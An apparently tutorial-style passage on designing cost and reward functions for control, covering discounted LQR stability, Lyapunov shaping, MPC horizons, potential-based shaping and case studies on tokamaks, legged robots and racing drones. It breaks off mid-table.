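Toso, Ye and Anderson (2025), in *Learning Stabilizing Policies via an Unstable Subspace Representation*, absorb the discount into the state. Define $\tilde x_k = \gamma^{k/2} x_k$ and $\tilde u_k = \gamma^{k/2} u_k$. Each term of the sum becomes $\tilde x_k^\top Q \tilde x_k + \tilde u_k^\top R \tilde u_k$, with no discount left, and the dynamics become

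$$\tilde x_{k+1} = \gamma^{(k+1)/2}(A x_k + B u_k) = \sqrt{\gamma}\,A\,\tilde x_k + \sqrt{\gamma}\,B\,\tilde u_k .$$

So the discounted problem is ordinary LQR for a system with matrices $\sqrt\gamma A$ and $\sqrt\gamma B$. Both problems have the same optimal gain $K$, because $u_k = -Kx_k$ is equivalent to $\tilde u_k = -K\tilde x_k$.

LQR guarantees that the scaled state $\tilde x_k$ shrinks to zero, but the real state is $\gamma^{-k/2}$ times as large. At γ = 0.6, it can grow by almost 29% per step while the scaled state still shrinks. In continuous time, *Is Bellman Equation Enough for Learning Control?* (You, Molu and Abraham, 2025) likewise finds that discounting is equivalent to controlling a system more stable than the real one.

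### An optimal controller that lets the state grow

Take a system with one state, $x_{k+1} = 1.2x_k + u_k$, which grows by 20% per step if left alone. Let the stage cost be $qx^2 + u^2$ with a small positive weight $q$. The optimal cost has the form $px^2$, and the Bellman equation is

$$p x^2 = \min_u \left\{ q x^2 + u^2 + \gamma p\,(1.2x + u)^2 \right\}.$$

The best command turns $x$ into $1.2x/(1+\gamma p)$. Substituting it back gives

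$$p = q + \frac{1.44\,\gamma p}{1 + \gamma p} .$$

As $q$ tends to zero, either $p$ tends to zero or $1 + \gamma p$ tends to $1.44\gamma$. If $1.44\gamma$ exceeds 1, doing nothing has an infinite cost for any positive $q$, so the optimal controller must act. In the limit, each step then multiplies the state by $1.2/(1.44\gamma) = 1/(1.2\gamma)$. If $1.44\gamma$ is below 1, doing nothing has a finite cost that tends to zero with $q$, so the optimal command also tends to zero and the factor tends to 1.2.

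| γ | Optimal command | Factor per step | State after 50 steps, starting from 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $-0.37x$ | 0.83 | 0.0001 |
| 0.9 | $-0.27x$ | 0.93 | 0.02 |
| 0.8 | $-0.16x$ | 1.04 | 7.7 |
| 0.6 | 0 | 1.2 | 9,100 |

The controller stabilises the system only if γ is above about 0.83. At γ = 0.8 it slows the growth but does not stop it. The cost penalises error and effort, as any regulator's cost does, and gives a stable system at γ = 1, so the instability at γ = 0.8 comes from the discounting.

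A larger state weight $q$ would also fix this. At γ = 0.8, the controller stabilises the system if $q$ is more than 1% of the weight on effort, and at γ = 0.6 if it is more than about 9%. The risk of instability is greatest when effort is penalised heavily and errors incur little penalty at first.

A learner may also find the wrong solution to the Bellman equation. You et al. prove that, under standard conditions, the undiscounted equation for a linear system with $n$ states has at least $\binom{2n}{n}$ solutions, of which exactly one stabilises the system. With four states, there are at least 70 solutions. With discounting, at most one solution stabilises the system, and possibly none does. In the one-state example at γ = 0.8, the two solutions give factors of 1.2 and 1.04, both above 1, so neither stabilises the system.

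### Testing for stability and repairing the controller

Without discounting, the optimal cost $V$ falls by exactly the stage cost at each step, so it serves as a Lyapunov function. With discounting, the Bellman equation $V(x) = \ell + \gamma V(x')$ rearranges to

$$V(x') - V(x) = \frac{1}{\gamma}\left[ (1-\gamma)V(x) - \ell \right].$$

With discounting, $V$ falls only if it is smaller than $\ell/(1-\gamma)$, the current stage cost times the horizon. In the one-state example at γ = 0.9, $V$ is $0.33x^2$ and the stage cost times the horizon is $0.75x^2$, so $V$ falls. At γ = 0.8 the figures are $0.19x^2$ and $0.13x^2$, so $V$ rises. In larger systems, failing this test doesn't prove instability, since some other function may still fall. *Stabilization Learning* (2026) makes the general point that a discounted value function doesn't guarantee stability by itself.

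For linear systems, de Brusse, Daafouz and colleagues (2025) give sharper tests in *Discounted LQR*. Their two-state example settles if left alone, yet the optimal controller makes it unstable for γ between 0.02 and 0.12. The test above confirms stability only from γ = 0.97 upwards. Writing $P$ for the matrix of the optimal cost, $V(x) = x^\top P x$, they prove that the controller is stabilising whenever

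$$\gamma^2 P B R^{-1} B^\top P + Q - (1-\gamma)P$$

is positive definite, which covers γ from 0.30 upwards. They get an exact test by adding a suitable quadratic term to $V$, and it recovers the full stable range. An engineer who knows $A$ and $B$ can simply compute the eigenvalues of the closed loop. The tests are meant for cases where an algorithm has learned the value function and needs to certify a controller from it, although the formula above still requires $B$.

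If the optimal controller does not stabilise the system, de Brusse and colleagues look for one that does and costs little more. One method minimises an upper bound on the discounted cost from a given starting state, with stability of the real system as a constraint. Another looks for a stabilising gain close to the optimal gain. They also adapt policy iteration, blending each proposed gain with the old one in a proportion that keeps the system stable. In the two-state example, the gain close to the optimal one cost less than 0.1% more than the optimum at every γ, while the cost-bound method cost up to 30% more. This is a single small system, but the 0.1% figure illustrates that a stable and an unstable controller may have nearly the same discounted cost.

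Toso and colleagues use this weakness to find a stabilising gain when the dynamics are unknown. They start with γ so low that doing nothing is acceptable (below 0.69 in the one-state example) and improve the gain by trial and error. They then raise γ a little and repeat, starting from the previous gain, until the gain stabilises the real system. To save data, they apply this procedure only to the directions in which the state grows.

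### Adding a Lyapunov function to the cost

A designer may want a small γ because it makes learning faster. Westenbroek, Castañeda and colleagues (2022), in *Lyapunov Design for Robust and Efficient Robotic Reinforcement Learning*, make this safer by adding the change in a function $W$ to the stage cost:

$$\tilde\ell(x,u) = \ell(x,u) + W(x') - W(x).$$

Ideally, $W$ is a control Lyapunov function, which means that it is zero at the target, positive elsewhere, and some command lowers it from every other state. A command that moves the system towards the target then earns an immediate benefit. (Potential-based shaping, which leaves the optimal policy unchanged, would multiply $W(x')$ by γ.)

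In the one-state example, set $W = x^2$ and γ = 0. With the original cost, the best command is zero. With the added term, the controller minimises $u^2 + (1.2x+u)^2$, so it chooses $u = -0.6x$ and the state shrinks by 40% per step. Westenbroek and colleagues prove that the optimal controller stabilises the system at every γ if, in every state, some command lowers $W$ by at least the stage cost. If $W$ is a rough guess, a larger γ can compensate, because the controller can then let $W$ rise temporarily.

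Their simulations compared how much experience training needed to reach similar tracking errors.

| Simulated task | Steps with the Lyapunov term | Steps with a standard cost |
|---|---|---|
| Four-legged robot following a commanded speed | About 2,000 | About 24,000 |
| Four-legged robot carrying an unknown load | About 22,000 | About 48,000 |
| Two-legged robot with doubled link masses | About 40,000 | Not reached after 1.2 million |

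On a real four-legged robot, a correction to an existing controller, trained with γ = 0 on five minutes of data, clearly improved speed tracking. No hand-designed $W$ was available for a real cart with a pole to swing up, so the value function of a controller trained in simulation at γ = 0.999 was used instead. That controller failed on the real cart. After one 10-second run of further training at γ = 0, it swung the pole up, and after a second run it did so reliably and recovered from pushes.

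The smaller γ doesn't explain all of these gains. In the simulation with the unknown load, both cost functions worked best at γ = 0.99, and learning was still faster with the Lyapunov term. The method also needs a model good enough to provide a reasonable $W$, and for the cart, the long-horizon learning had already happened in simulation.

In *Stability of Control Lyapunov Function Guided Reinforcement Learning*, Olkin, Compton and Ames (2026) study a related reward that penalises the controller for the size of the Lyapunov function and for letting it fall too slowly. They prove that the optimal controller brings the state to the target exponentially fast from nearby states, for any γ between 0 and 1. If an effort penalty is added, as designers do in practice, the result again requires a condition on γ. They trained a humanoid to walk with such rewards, but their proofs only cover stabilising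 a fixed point.

### Short horizons in MPC

MPC can also fail to stabilise a system if its horizon is short and it has no terminal cost. Let $q$ be 0.01 in the one-state example. The discounted controller stabilises the system if $\gamma$ is above 0.8, which means an effective horizon, $1/(1-\gamma)$, of more than five steps. MPC without a terminal cost needs at least nine steps. With eight, the state grows by about 0.4% per step, because the plan ends before the cost includes enough of the growth. Westenbroek and colleagues note that $1/(1-\gamma)$ plays essentially the same role in stability proofs as the length of the MPC horizon.

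A terminal cost can make up for the missing steps. If the terminal cost is the undiscounted cost-to-go, which is $0.44x^2$ in the limit of small $q$, even a one-step plan gives the LQR command, which multiplies the state by 0.83 per step. The terminal cost doesn't have to match the cost-to-go exactly. According to Westenbroek and colleagues, using a valid control Lyapunov function as the terminal cost is roughly enough to make MPC stabilising at any horizon.

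An alternative is to require the plan to end in a terminal set. If a one-step plan must end at zero, the command is $-1.2x$, and the system reaches zero in one step. This takes $1.44x^2$ of effort, compared with $0.44x^2$ for the optimal controller, and a weak motor might not be able to produce the command. A longer horizon reduces the effort and makes the requirement easier to meet.

### When designers use average reward instead

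Some tasks never settle at zero cost. A swimming robot should keep moving and a pump should keep pumping, so an undiscounted total would grow without limit. The average-reward formulation maximises the long-run reward per step,

$$\rho^\pi = \lim_{N\to\infty} \frac{1}{N}\, \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{k=0}^{N-1} r(x_k,u_k)\right].$$

In *Average-Reward Soft Actor-Critic*, Adamczyk, Makarenko and colleagues (2025) argue for maximizing average reward because γ often has no physical meaning and discounted training neglects behaviour on timescales beyond $1/(1-\gamma)$. Their example is Swimmer, a standard simulated task on which a widely used discounted algorithm does badly at the default γ = 0.99 and succeeds only after careful tuning.

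Without discounting, the Bellman operator is no longer a contraction, so convergence is harder to prove. Many researchers therefore train with a discounted algorithm and judge the resulting policy by its average reward, as *An Empirical Study of Deep Reinforcement Learning in Continuing Tasks* (2025) does. If γ is close enough to 1, an optimal discounted policy also has the best average reward. But *Average Reward Reinforcement Learning for Omega-Regular and Mean-Payoff Objectives* (2025) warns that raising γ this far can make learning slow and unstable.

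Long-run average cost would be a poor objective for the cart, because it is zero whether the cart stops on the mark after three seconds or after three hours. An undiscounted total cost distinguishes the two, and it stays finite because the cart comes to rest. If random disturbances keep pushing the cart off the mark, the total becomes infinite and engineers minimise the average cost instead. For a linear system with a quadratic cost and independent random disturbances, the undiscounted LQR gain achieves the lowest average.

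## Why can a reward that states the goal correctly fail to train a controller?

A learner improves by comparing the returns of slightly different behaviours. A reward that ranks every finished controller correctly can still be useless early in training if everything an untrained controller tries earns nearly the same return. The reward must therefore be highest for the intended behaviour and also distinguish better from worse attempts while the controller is still far from it.

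### Sparse rewards, exploration and credit

Suppose the cart's designer deletes the quadratic terms and keeps only the bonus $B$ for ending within 1 centimetre of the mark and nearly at rest. This reward states the goal exactly, but it is sparse: almost every step receives zero reward. An untrained network issues nearly random commands. If each command is an independent draw between −2 and 2 m/s², about one run in 60,000 ends with the bonus, and the true rate is lower because many runs leave the track first. All other runs return zero. Because REINFORCE scales its updates by the return, a batch without a success leaves the network unchanged.

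Exploration is the problem of finding a behaviour worth reinforcing, and credit assignment is the problem of working out which commands contributed to the reward. When a run earns the bonus, REINFORCE gives all 50 commands the same credit, including those that pushed the cart the wrong way. These errors average out over many successful runs, but the learner has too few successful runs for this to happen.

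*A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) distinguishes sparse rewards from delayed rewards, which arrive long after the commands that caused them, and from coarse rewards, which give a whole run a single score. The cart's bonus is sparse, delayed, and coarse.

A dense reward, such as minus the squared distance to the target, changes at every step, so the learner can distinguish better actions from worse ones from the first batch of training data. But this reward also favors some paths to the target over others, and those preferences may conflict with the goal.

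### The bicycle that rode in circles

Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, trained a controller to balance a simulated bicycle and ride it to a goal. Their first reward function gave a reward for riding towards the goal and no penalty for riding away from it. The controller rode in circles around the starting point, with a radius of 20 to 50 metres, because it earned a reward on the half of each lap that led towards the goal and lost nothing on the way back.

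Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, gives an example in which a bonus for progress rewards going back and forth. Four places lie in a row, with the goal beyond the last one. Each move between places has a reward of −1, and the move onto the goal has a reward of 100. To speed up learning, the designer adds 3 to the reward for every move between places that goes toward the goal. A move forward now earns 2 and a move back earns −1, so going back and forth once adds 1 to the total. Without discounting, the direct route from the first place earns 106, a route with one such detour earns 107, and each further detour adds another 1.

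Subtracting 3 for every move in the wrong direction fixes this. A move back then gives a reward of −4, and going back and forth gives a total of −2, as it did before the designer added the bonus.

### Why potential-based shaping is safe

Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell generalised this repair in 1999. The designer chooses a potential $\Phi(x)$, a number for each state that is higher in more promising states, and adds to each reward the bonus

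$$F(x,x') = \gamma\,\Phi(x') - \Phi(x).$$

Their theorem states that this bonus leaves the set of optimal policies unchanged. To see why, add up the discounted bonuses over an episode of $T$ steps:

$$
\begin{aligned}
\sum_{k=0}^{T-1}\gamma^k F(x_k,x_{k+1}) &= \big(\gamma\Phi(x_1)-\Phi(x_0)\big)+\big(\gamma^2\Phi(x_2)-\gamma\Phi(x_1)\big)+\dots+\big(\gamma^T\Phi(x_T)-\gamma^{T-1}\Phi(x_{T-1})\big)\\
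&= \gamma^T\Phi(x_T)-\Phi(x_0).
\end{aligned}
$$

Every potential between the first and the last appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so these terms cancel. If $\Phi$ is zero where the episode ends, the bonuses change the return by $-\Phi(x_0)$, which depends only on the starting state.

The same argument works from any state. Let $Q(x,u)$ be the expected return from issuing command $u$ in state $x$ and acting optimally afterwards. Shaping changes this to $Q(x,u)-\Phi(x)$. It subtracts the same amount for every command available in a state, so the best command stays the best, and a policy is optimal with the bonus exactly when it is optimal without it. Klassen adds that every policy's value shifts in this way, so near-optimal policies also stay near-optimal.

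In a task that never ends, $\gamma^T\Phi(x_T)$ shrinks to zero if $\gamma$ is below 1 and the potential is bounded. In a task that ends, the term may not vanish, so the designer has to account for it. In the earlier example, where a knock has sent the cart towards the right-hand end of the track, recovering returns −10 and leaving the track returns −3. A penalty of 10 for leaving lowers that return to −13, which makes recovering the better choice. Suppose the designer then adds shaping with the potential $\Phi = 20p$, because the cart usually has to move right. Without discounting, shaping adds the final potential to the return and subtracts the starting potential, which is the same in both cases. The final potential is 0 on the mark and 10 at the end of the track. Before the starting potential is subtracted, leaving therefore scores −3 and recovering scores −10, so the best policy is to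 drive off the track.

The standard remedy, as Bahrpeyma explains, is to set $\Phi = 0$ in every terminal state, whatever the formula gives there. But when a time-out only interrupts training, the learner should use the real potential of the last state, because that state's value estimate stands in for the rest of the task.

Ng, Harada and Russell also proved that if the designer knows nothing about the dynamics, no other bonus that depends only on a single transition is safe in every task, apart from rescaling the reward.

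### Choosing a potential

The ideal potential is the optimal value function. In a deterministic task, the shaped reward is then zero for the best command and negative for every other, so the learner can judge a command by its immediate reward alone. A designer who knew that function would not need to train a controller, but a rough guess at it can help. Klassen describes a grid on which each step earns a reward of −1 and a move goes in the intended direction 80% of the time and in a random direction otherwise. A reasonable guess is minus the distance to the goal divided by 0.8.

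Wiewiora proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that a learner with shaping makes the same updates as one without shaping whose initial value estimates equal the potential. A bad potential can therefore mislead the learner badly in the short run, but it is harmless in the long run because experience gradually overwrites the initial estimates. The result applies to learners that store their estimates in a table, and Bahrpeyma warns against assuming it for neural networks. The shaping theorem itself concerns optimal policies and does not guarantee that training will reach one, or how quickly it will approach one.

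Designers often add progress bonuses without checking that they have this form, including in published rewards for autonomous driving.

### Squared errors near the target

Potential-based shaping leaves the task reward unchanged, but the form of that reward also matters, even among forms that agree on the best final state. *On-line Reinforcement Learning for Nonlinear Motion Control* (Engel and Babuška, 2014) compares three forms on a simulated robot arm with one joint. The motor has to raise the arm from hanging straight down to horizontal and hold it there against gravity. The penalty at each step is 5 times the position error plus 0.1 times the speed, with both quantities squared, taken as absolute values, or replaced by their square roots. The reward does not penalise effort, so it gives the controller no reason to stop short of horizontal.

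| Form of the penalty | Average final error | Time until learning settled |
|---|---|---|
| Squared | 0.142 radians (8°) | 136 seconds |
| Absolute value | 0.045 radians (3°) | 142 seconds |
| Square root | 0.249 radians (14°) | Did not settle |

The averages cover 50 training experiments for each form. With the squared penalty, the arm moved quickly to the neighbourhood of the target and stayed 8 degrees away from it. The initial error of 1.57 radians is about 16 times an error of 0.1, but its square is about 250 times as large. In a typical run, the first ten steps accounted for more than 90% of the total squared penalty, compared with about 60% of the absolute one. Over a two-second trial, braking slightly early therefore reduced the speed penalty by more than the leftover error added to the total. Longer trials would not have helped, because discounting shrinks the later errors faster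 than they accumulate. LQR avoids this problem because it adds up the error forever without discounting.

An exact optimiser would still remove the error. If the arm creeps towards the target, the reduction in the position penalty is proportional to its speed, while the speed penalty grows with the square of the speed, so a slow enough creep always lowers the total penalty. But the gain is small, and a learner that estimates returns from noisy trials can easily miss it. The square root gives small errors the most weight, yet some runs that used it oscillated without settling. Engel and Babuška could not explain why, so the comparison supports the absolute value for this arm but doesn't give a general rule.

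### How the plasma reward combines its errors

The TCV tokamak controllers have to keep the plasma at a set current, make its outline pass through 32 target points, and place any X-points where the physicists want them. Degrave and colleagues compute the error in each quantity, convert it to a score between 0 and 1, and combine the scores into one reward.

For the conversion, Tracey and colleagues use a curve with two settings, called "good" and "bad". For an error $e$, the score is

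$$q(e)=\min\left(1,\ \frac{2}{1+19^{z}}\right),\qquad z=\frac{e-\text{good}}{\text{bad}-\text{good}}.$$

An error at or below the "good" value scores 1, an error equal to the "bad" value scores 0.1, and the score falls quickly towards 0 for larger errors. For the outline, Degrave and colleagues set "good" to 0.5 centimetres and "bad" to 5 centimetres by default. Tracey and colleagues tried stricter values of 0 and 2.5 centimetres.

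| Error | Default score | Strict score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 cm | 1 | 0.88 |
| 0.5 cm | 1 | 0.71 |
| 1 cm | 0.84 | 0.47 |
| 2.5 cm | 0.43 | 0.10 |
| 5 cm | 0.10 | 0.006 |
| 10 cm | 0.004 | 0.00002 |

Both rewards fall as the error grows, so a controller that kept the error as small as possible at every step would be optimal under either. But a learner that reduces its error from 5 to 4 centimetres gains 0.08 under the default reward and only 0.01 under the strict version. Closer to the target, reducing the error from 0.5 to 0.2 centimetres gains 0.17 under the strict version and nothing under the default.

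The scores $q_i$, with weights $w_i$, then go through a function called SmoothMax:

$$S=\frac{\sum_i w_i\, q_i\, e^{\alpha q_i}}{\sum_i w_i\, e^{\alpha q_i}}.$$

At $\alpha = 0$, the combined reward is a weighted average of the scores. When $\alpha$ is strongly negative, it stays close to the lowest score. For two equally weighted scores of 0.9 and 0.1, the average is 0.5, but the combined reward at $\alpha=-5$ is 0.11. Raising the lower score to 0.2 doubles the reward to 0.22, while raising the higher score to 1 slightly reduces it. The learner can therefore lose reward by improving an easy part of the task while a hard part is going badly.

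Degrave and colleagues chose reward functions that would give some signal when errors are large and still encourage precision later. They also tried to specify no more than necessary. When they specified only the plasma's position and current, the learner produced a rounder plasma, which removed the vertical instability even though the reward did not include that goal.

### The same strictness on an easy and a hard task

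In the easy task, the controller takes over a plasma that already has the right shape and must keep it in that shape. The strict reward cut the average shape error from 0.57 to 0.20 centimetres in simulation. The default reward stops rising once the error falls to 0.5 centimetres, which is roughly where the controllers trained with it ended up.

The hard task is the "snowflake", a configuration that spreads the plasma's exhaust over several places on the wall. The controller has to create two X-points some distance apart and then bring them together. On the real machine, Degrave and colleagues' controller had a root-mean-square error of 0.65 centimetres for the outline but 3.7 centimetres for the X-points. Tracey and colleagues therefore applied the strict settings to the X-point score, in one version during the extra training phase described above and in another from the start of training.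 They ran each version five times in simulation.

| Training | Shape error | X-point error | Plasma current error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default reward | 1.12 cm | 0.67 cm | 0.8% |
| Strict from the start | 4.54 cm | 1.20 cm | 6.1% |
| Default, then strict | 0.85 cm | 0.29 cm | 0.7% |
| Default, then more of the default | 0.72 cm | 0.54 cm | 0.5% |

Using a strict reward from the start made every error larger, including the X-point error it was meant to reduce. Results varied widely between runs, so the exact figures are uncertain, but Tracey and colleagues report that these controllers typically never got the second X-point into place. An X-point several centimetres off scored almost nothing, and moving it a little closer barely changed the score. SmoothMax made this worse because the near-zero X-point score dominated the reward and hid improvements in controlling the outline, which might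 have helped the learner discover how to form the X-points.

The easy task starts at its target, where the strict curve is steep, so the learner needs little exploration. In the two-phase version of the hard task, training with the default reward first brings the X-points to within 0.67 centimetres of their targets. Reducing the error from there to 0.29 centimetres raises the X-point score by 0.21 under the strict settings, compared with 0.06 under the default ones, so the learner can follow the strict reward from the start of the second phase.

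The default reward can also leave a learner stuck. In the task that takes the plasma through several shapes, the reward climbed smoothly to about 80 out of 100 and then stayed there, for several days in the standard setup. The controller could hold, stretch and move the plasma but had not learned to make an X-point define its edge. It had to discover how to do this at the right moment of a long episode, which is why starting some simulators partway through the task helped so much.

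### Reward schedules

Even if a loose reward helps early in training and a strict one helps later, tightening the reward gradually may not work as well as keeping it strict throughout. Tracey and colleagues tried gradual tightening on the easy task, lowering "bad" from 10 to 2.5 centimetres over 6 million updates with "good" at 0. The shape error was 0.49 centimetres, which was not significantly better than the default's 0.57 and much worse than the fixed strict reward's 0.20, even though "bad" stayed at 2.5 centimetres for about the last 40% of training.

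They suspect that the value network is the problem. While the reward keeps changing, the network receives different targets for the same state, and none of its inputs indicate that the reward has changed. Stored experience keeps its old rewards until newer data replace it. The random variation in the commands also shrinks during training, so the learner explores less by the time the reward becomes strict. No experiment separated these possible causes. The two-phase version changed the reward only once, after the controller had become competent, which may be why it worked.

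A designer can vary a shaping bonus over time without changing the optimal policies. Sam Devlin and Daniel Kudenko showed in 2012 that the bonus $\gamma\Phi_{k+1}(x')-\Phi_k(x)$ still telescopes if each state's potential is the one used at the time the system occupies that state. But Bahrpeyma points out that the theorem doesn't cover the effect of a moving target on a value network, and that the proof fails if stored data pair an old potential with a newer one. The theorem also doesn't cover tightening the definitions of "good" and "bad", because that changes the task reward. Lee recommends keeping the final objective in the reward throughout any schedule and testing against the final task metric at every stage.

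### Tokamak controllers since 2025

Subbotin and colleagues used the same curve and SmoothMax for DIII-D, with one score each for the outline, the plasma's centre and the X-point. They set "good" to 0 and "bad" to 8 centimetres. This avoids both faults because the score never levels off near the target and still responds to errors of several centimetres. The episode ends if the error exceeds 16 centimetres, beyond which the score is almost flat. Training also started from recorded plasma states close to the target shape. Training a controller took about 500,000 simulated steps on average and less than a day.

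The trained controllers reached 70 to 80% of the maximum return, which would mean errors of 1.1 to 1.7 centimetres if all three errors were equal and constant. In 11 experiments on the real machine, the average error was usually at most 1.2 centimetres for the outline and 0.7 for the centre. The X-point's height was off by about 4 centimetres, which Subbotin and colleagues attribute to currents at the plasma's edge that training had not controlled. A stricter reward would probably not fix this, because the reward measures the X-point's error in the simulator, not on the real machine.

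A controller can also fall short because its inputs lack information it needs. Degrave and colleagues' controllers held the plasma current slightly off target. Their network received only the present measurements and targets, so it could not add up past errors. Tracey and colleagues added the average current error so far as an input, which reduced the offset considerably in simulation.

Xing, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement learning for vertical position control on the EXL-50U spherical tokamak*, likewise added an integral of the error, this time outside the network. Their controller has the simpler goal of holding the plasma at a set height. In seven representative experiments on the Chinese machine, its average error was typically 1 to 5 millimetres, similar to that of the conventional controller, and it used less coil effort. *Model-resilient multivariable tokamak feedback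 control using reinforcement learning* (2026) also uses a short reward, which combines the errors in the plasma's stored energy and in a measure of how the magnetic field twists at the plasma's edge, and gives −1 for a failed step. That work was in simulation, and neither result shows how well a short reward would work for a task as hard to discover as the snowflake.

### Rewards with many terms

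Walking robots need more terms, because a designer who rewards only speed may get a gait that would damage the machine. Rudin and colleagues used nine for their four-legged robot. According to Lee's lecture notes from September 2026, the usual terms reward following the commanded velocity and penalize energy use, slipping feet and unsafe body motion. The table applies these terms to three behaviours of a robot that should walk at 1 m/s, with invented scores per step.

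| Term | Standing still | Stumbling forward | Walking well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Following the commanded velocity | 0.02 | 0.40 | 0.95 |
| Energy use | 0 | −0.30 | −0.15 |
| Slipping feet | 0 | −0.20 | −0.02 |
| Unsafe body motion | 0 | −0.20 | −0.03 |
| **Total** | **0.02** | **−0.30** | **0.75** |

Walking well earns the highest reward, as it should. But an untrained robot can't walk well, and its clumsy attempts score worse than standing still. A learner that improves by small steps may therefore settle on standing still, and training it longer may not help, because every slightly more active gait scores worse.

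Multiplying all three penalties by 0.4 would raise the reward for stumbling to 0.12, above that for standing still, and walking well would still score highest at 0.87. The designer could restore the penalties once the robot can walk, though this risks the problems Tracey and colleagues had with their schedule. Lee describes a different order, which emphasises stable foot contact early and accurate tracking later. Bahrpeyma reviews some methods in which a language model writes the reward code and revises it after each round of training.

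Lee also advises recording each term separately during training. If the robot in the table goes from stumbling to standing still, its total reward rises from −0.30 to 0.02, which looks like progress, but the velocity term falls from 0.40 to 0.02.

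## Do classical cost functions avoid the problem?

A quadratic cost avoids some of the problems that make rewards hard to design. When the dynamics are linear and the limits are simple, a solver reliably finds the best plan, the weights don't have to enforce the limits, and engineers can often prove that the controller is stable.

A cost function is also easier to inspect. Jeon and colleagues point out that the designer of an MPC controller can look at the path the controller predicted, the limits it respected and the size of each cost term. They write that in reinforcement learning, small changes in the reward weights can lead to drastically different policies, some of which exploit numerical quirks of the simulator.

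Most of these advantages belong to one kind of cost function, which penalizes distance from a target state or a reference path. How safe it is as a specification depends on how good a proxy staying close to the reference is for doing the task.

### Tracking as a proxy

For the cart, the two are nearly the same, because the task is to reach a state and stay there. Tasks such as winning a race or reducing a heating bill have no target state. For these, engineers usually have a planner turn the task into a reference trajectory, a list of states with times attached, and a controller then minimises the squared deviation from it. The controller's cost no longer measures performance on the original task. Gros (2025), in *Intro to RL-MPC*, a set of lectures for doctoral students, describes the cost in traditional MPC as a device for tracking a reference, "not representative of the system performance".

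Jeon and colleagues' humanoid controller shows how many assumptions can go into a reference. Its cost penalises departures from a commanded speed and body height, a standard joint pose, and vertical foot forces equal to the robot's weight divided by the number of contact points. No term penalises falling over. The designers also set the weights on horizontal position to zero so the controller would not react to drift in the position estimate. Each of these choices is a guess about what good walking looks like, much like the terms in a walking reward.

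A stability proof shows that the system converges to the reference, whether or not the reference is a good one, so it doesn't test such guesses. In economic MPC, designers instead put energy, time or money directly into the cost. But Gros notes that economic MPC needs a different stability theory, and that the robustness MPC has historically shown does not hold when the system is random. A designer who moves the cost closer to the task therefore loses some of the advantages of a classical cost.

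The weights also need tuning. According to *Cost-Matching Model Predictive Control for Efficient Reinforcement Learning in Humanoid Locomotion* (Cai, Vamvoudakis and colleagues, 2026), MPC for humanoids often relies heavily on experts to tune the cost weights and terminal penalties, because its fast, simplified models leave out effects that matter on the robot.

### Three objectives for a racing drone

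Song, Romero and colleagues (2023), in *Reaching the Limit in Autonomous Racing*, tested how much the choice of proxy matters. A drone had to fly through seven gates in a fixed order in the least time. As an optimal control problem, this has one cost term, the finishing time, with the gates as constraints. Solving it for the drone's full dynamics takes hours, so a controller cannot re-solve it at every step. The study compares three proxies that a controller can use instead.

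The first is trajectory tracking. A planner computes the time-optimal trajectory beforehand, and MPC then minimises

$$\sum_{k=0}^{N} \left[ (x_k - x_k^{\text{ref}})^\top Q\,(x_k - x_k^{\text{ref}}) + (u_k - u_k^{\text{ref}})^\top R\,(u_k - u_k^{\text{ref}}) \right],$$

so the drone has to be in the right place at the right time.

The second is contouring control, which treats the reference as a path without a timetable. A simple planner that models the drone as a point mass draws the path. At each step, MPC then minimises

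$$\sum_{k=0}^{N} \left( e_k^\top Q\, e_k + \omega_k^\top R\,\omega_k \right) - \rho\,\theta_N,$$

where $e_k$ is the distance from the path, $\omega_k$ is the drone's rate of rotation and $\theta_N$ is the distance travelled along the path by the end of the plan. The weight $\rho$ sets how much deviation the controller accepts for extra speed.

The third is a reward for gate progress, which needs no reference at all. With the drone at $p_k$ and the centre of the next gate at $g_k$, the reward is

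$$r_k = \|g_k - p_{k-1}\| - \|g_k - p_k\| - 0.01\,\|\omega_k\| .$$

A collision gives −10 and finishing gives +10. Song and colleagues trained a network on this reward with PPO.

Gate progress is also a proxy for lap time, which Song and colleagues chose because lap time alone is too sparse a signal. Without discounting, the progress terms telescope, so the total reward is almost the same for a slow lap as for a fast one. The preference for speed must therefore come from discounting or the limited episode length.

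### Success rates in simulation and on the real drone

All three controllers used the same simple "nominal" model of the drone, either for planning or for training. The researchers tested them on that model, on a more realistic aerodynamic model and on a real drone. Each simulated test had 50 random starting positions and a delay of 40 milliseconds. The tests on the nominal model also varied thrust and drag, so the controllers' predictions were slightly wrong even there.

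| Tested on | Trajectory tracking | Contouring control | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal model | 44%, 4.92 s | 76%, 5.03 s | 100%, 5.14 s |
| Realistic model | 0% | 20%, 5.34 s | 100%, 5.26 s |
| Real drone | 0% | 50%, 5.54 s | 85%, 5.35 s |

The percentages are success rates, and the times are average lap times. Trajectory tracking was the fastest method on the nominal model but the least reliable in every setting. A time-optimal trajectory always uses all the available motor power, so a drone that falls behind has no power left to catch up. The reference point keeps moving, and the controller may cut a corner or attempt an impossible manoeuvre to follow it. The real drone crashed immediately after launch when using this method. Contouring control can let the drone fall behind schedule, which probably explains why it did better.

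Both classical methods can fly the real track reliably at lower speeds. In earlier work, one group planned the trajectory with less thrust than the drone could deliver and completed every lap, averaging 6.12 seconds. Contouring control averaged 5.8 seconds after an expert tuned it at the track. With badly chosen weights, it either hit the gates or flew too cautiously. Reward designers complain about the same kind of trial-and-error tuning, but here it was done on a real drone.

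Song and colleagues also built a more powerful drone to find the learned controller's limits. It reached 108 km/h and accelerations above 12 g, and completed all 15 laps of a test on the same track. On another track, the controller beat three professional pilots, including two international champions, who had practised there for a week. The controller had two advantages over them, a shorter reaction time and almost perfect position measurements from a motion-capture system.

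### Separating the optimiser from the objective

The learned controller differed from the controllers it was compared with in both optimisation method and objective, so either could explain the result. Song and colleagues hypothesised that reinforcement learning might find better solutions for the same objective, or that it might optimise a more suitable objective.

One experiment tested whether reinforcement learning was the better optimiser by training a network on the trajectory-tracking cost, with the same weight matrices as MPC. The network tracked the reference worse than MPC did on both the nominal and the realistic model, so reinforcement learning was not the better optimiser. The network still matched the optimal lap time of about 4.9 seconds on the nominal model, but both controllers failed on the realistic one.

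To test the second, they used the same learning algorithm with two objectives, and without varying the drone's parameters during training.

| | Tracking cost | Gate-progress reward |
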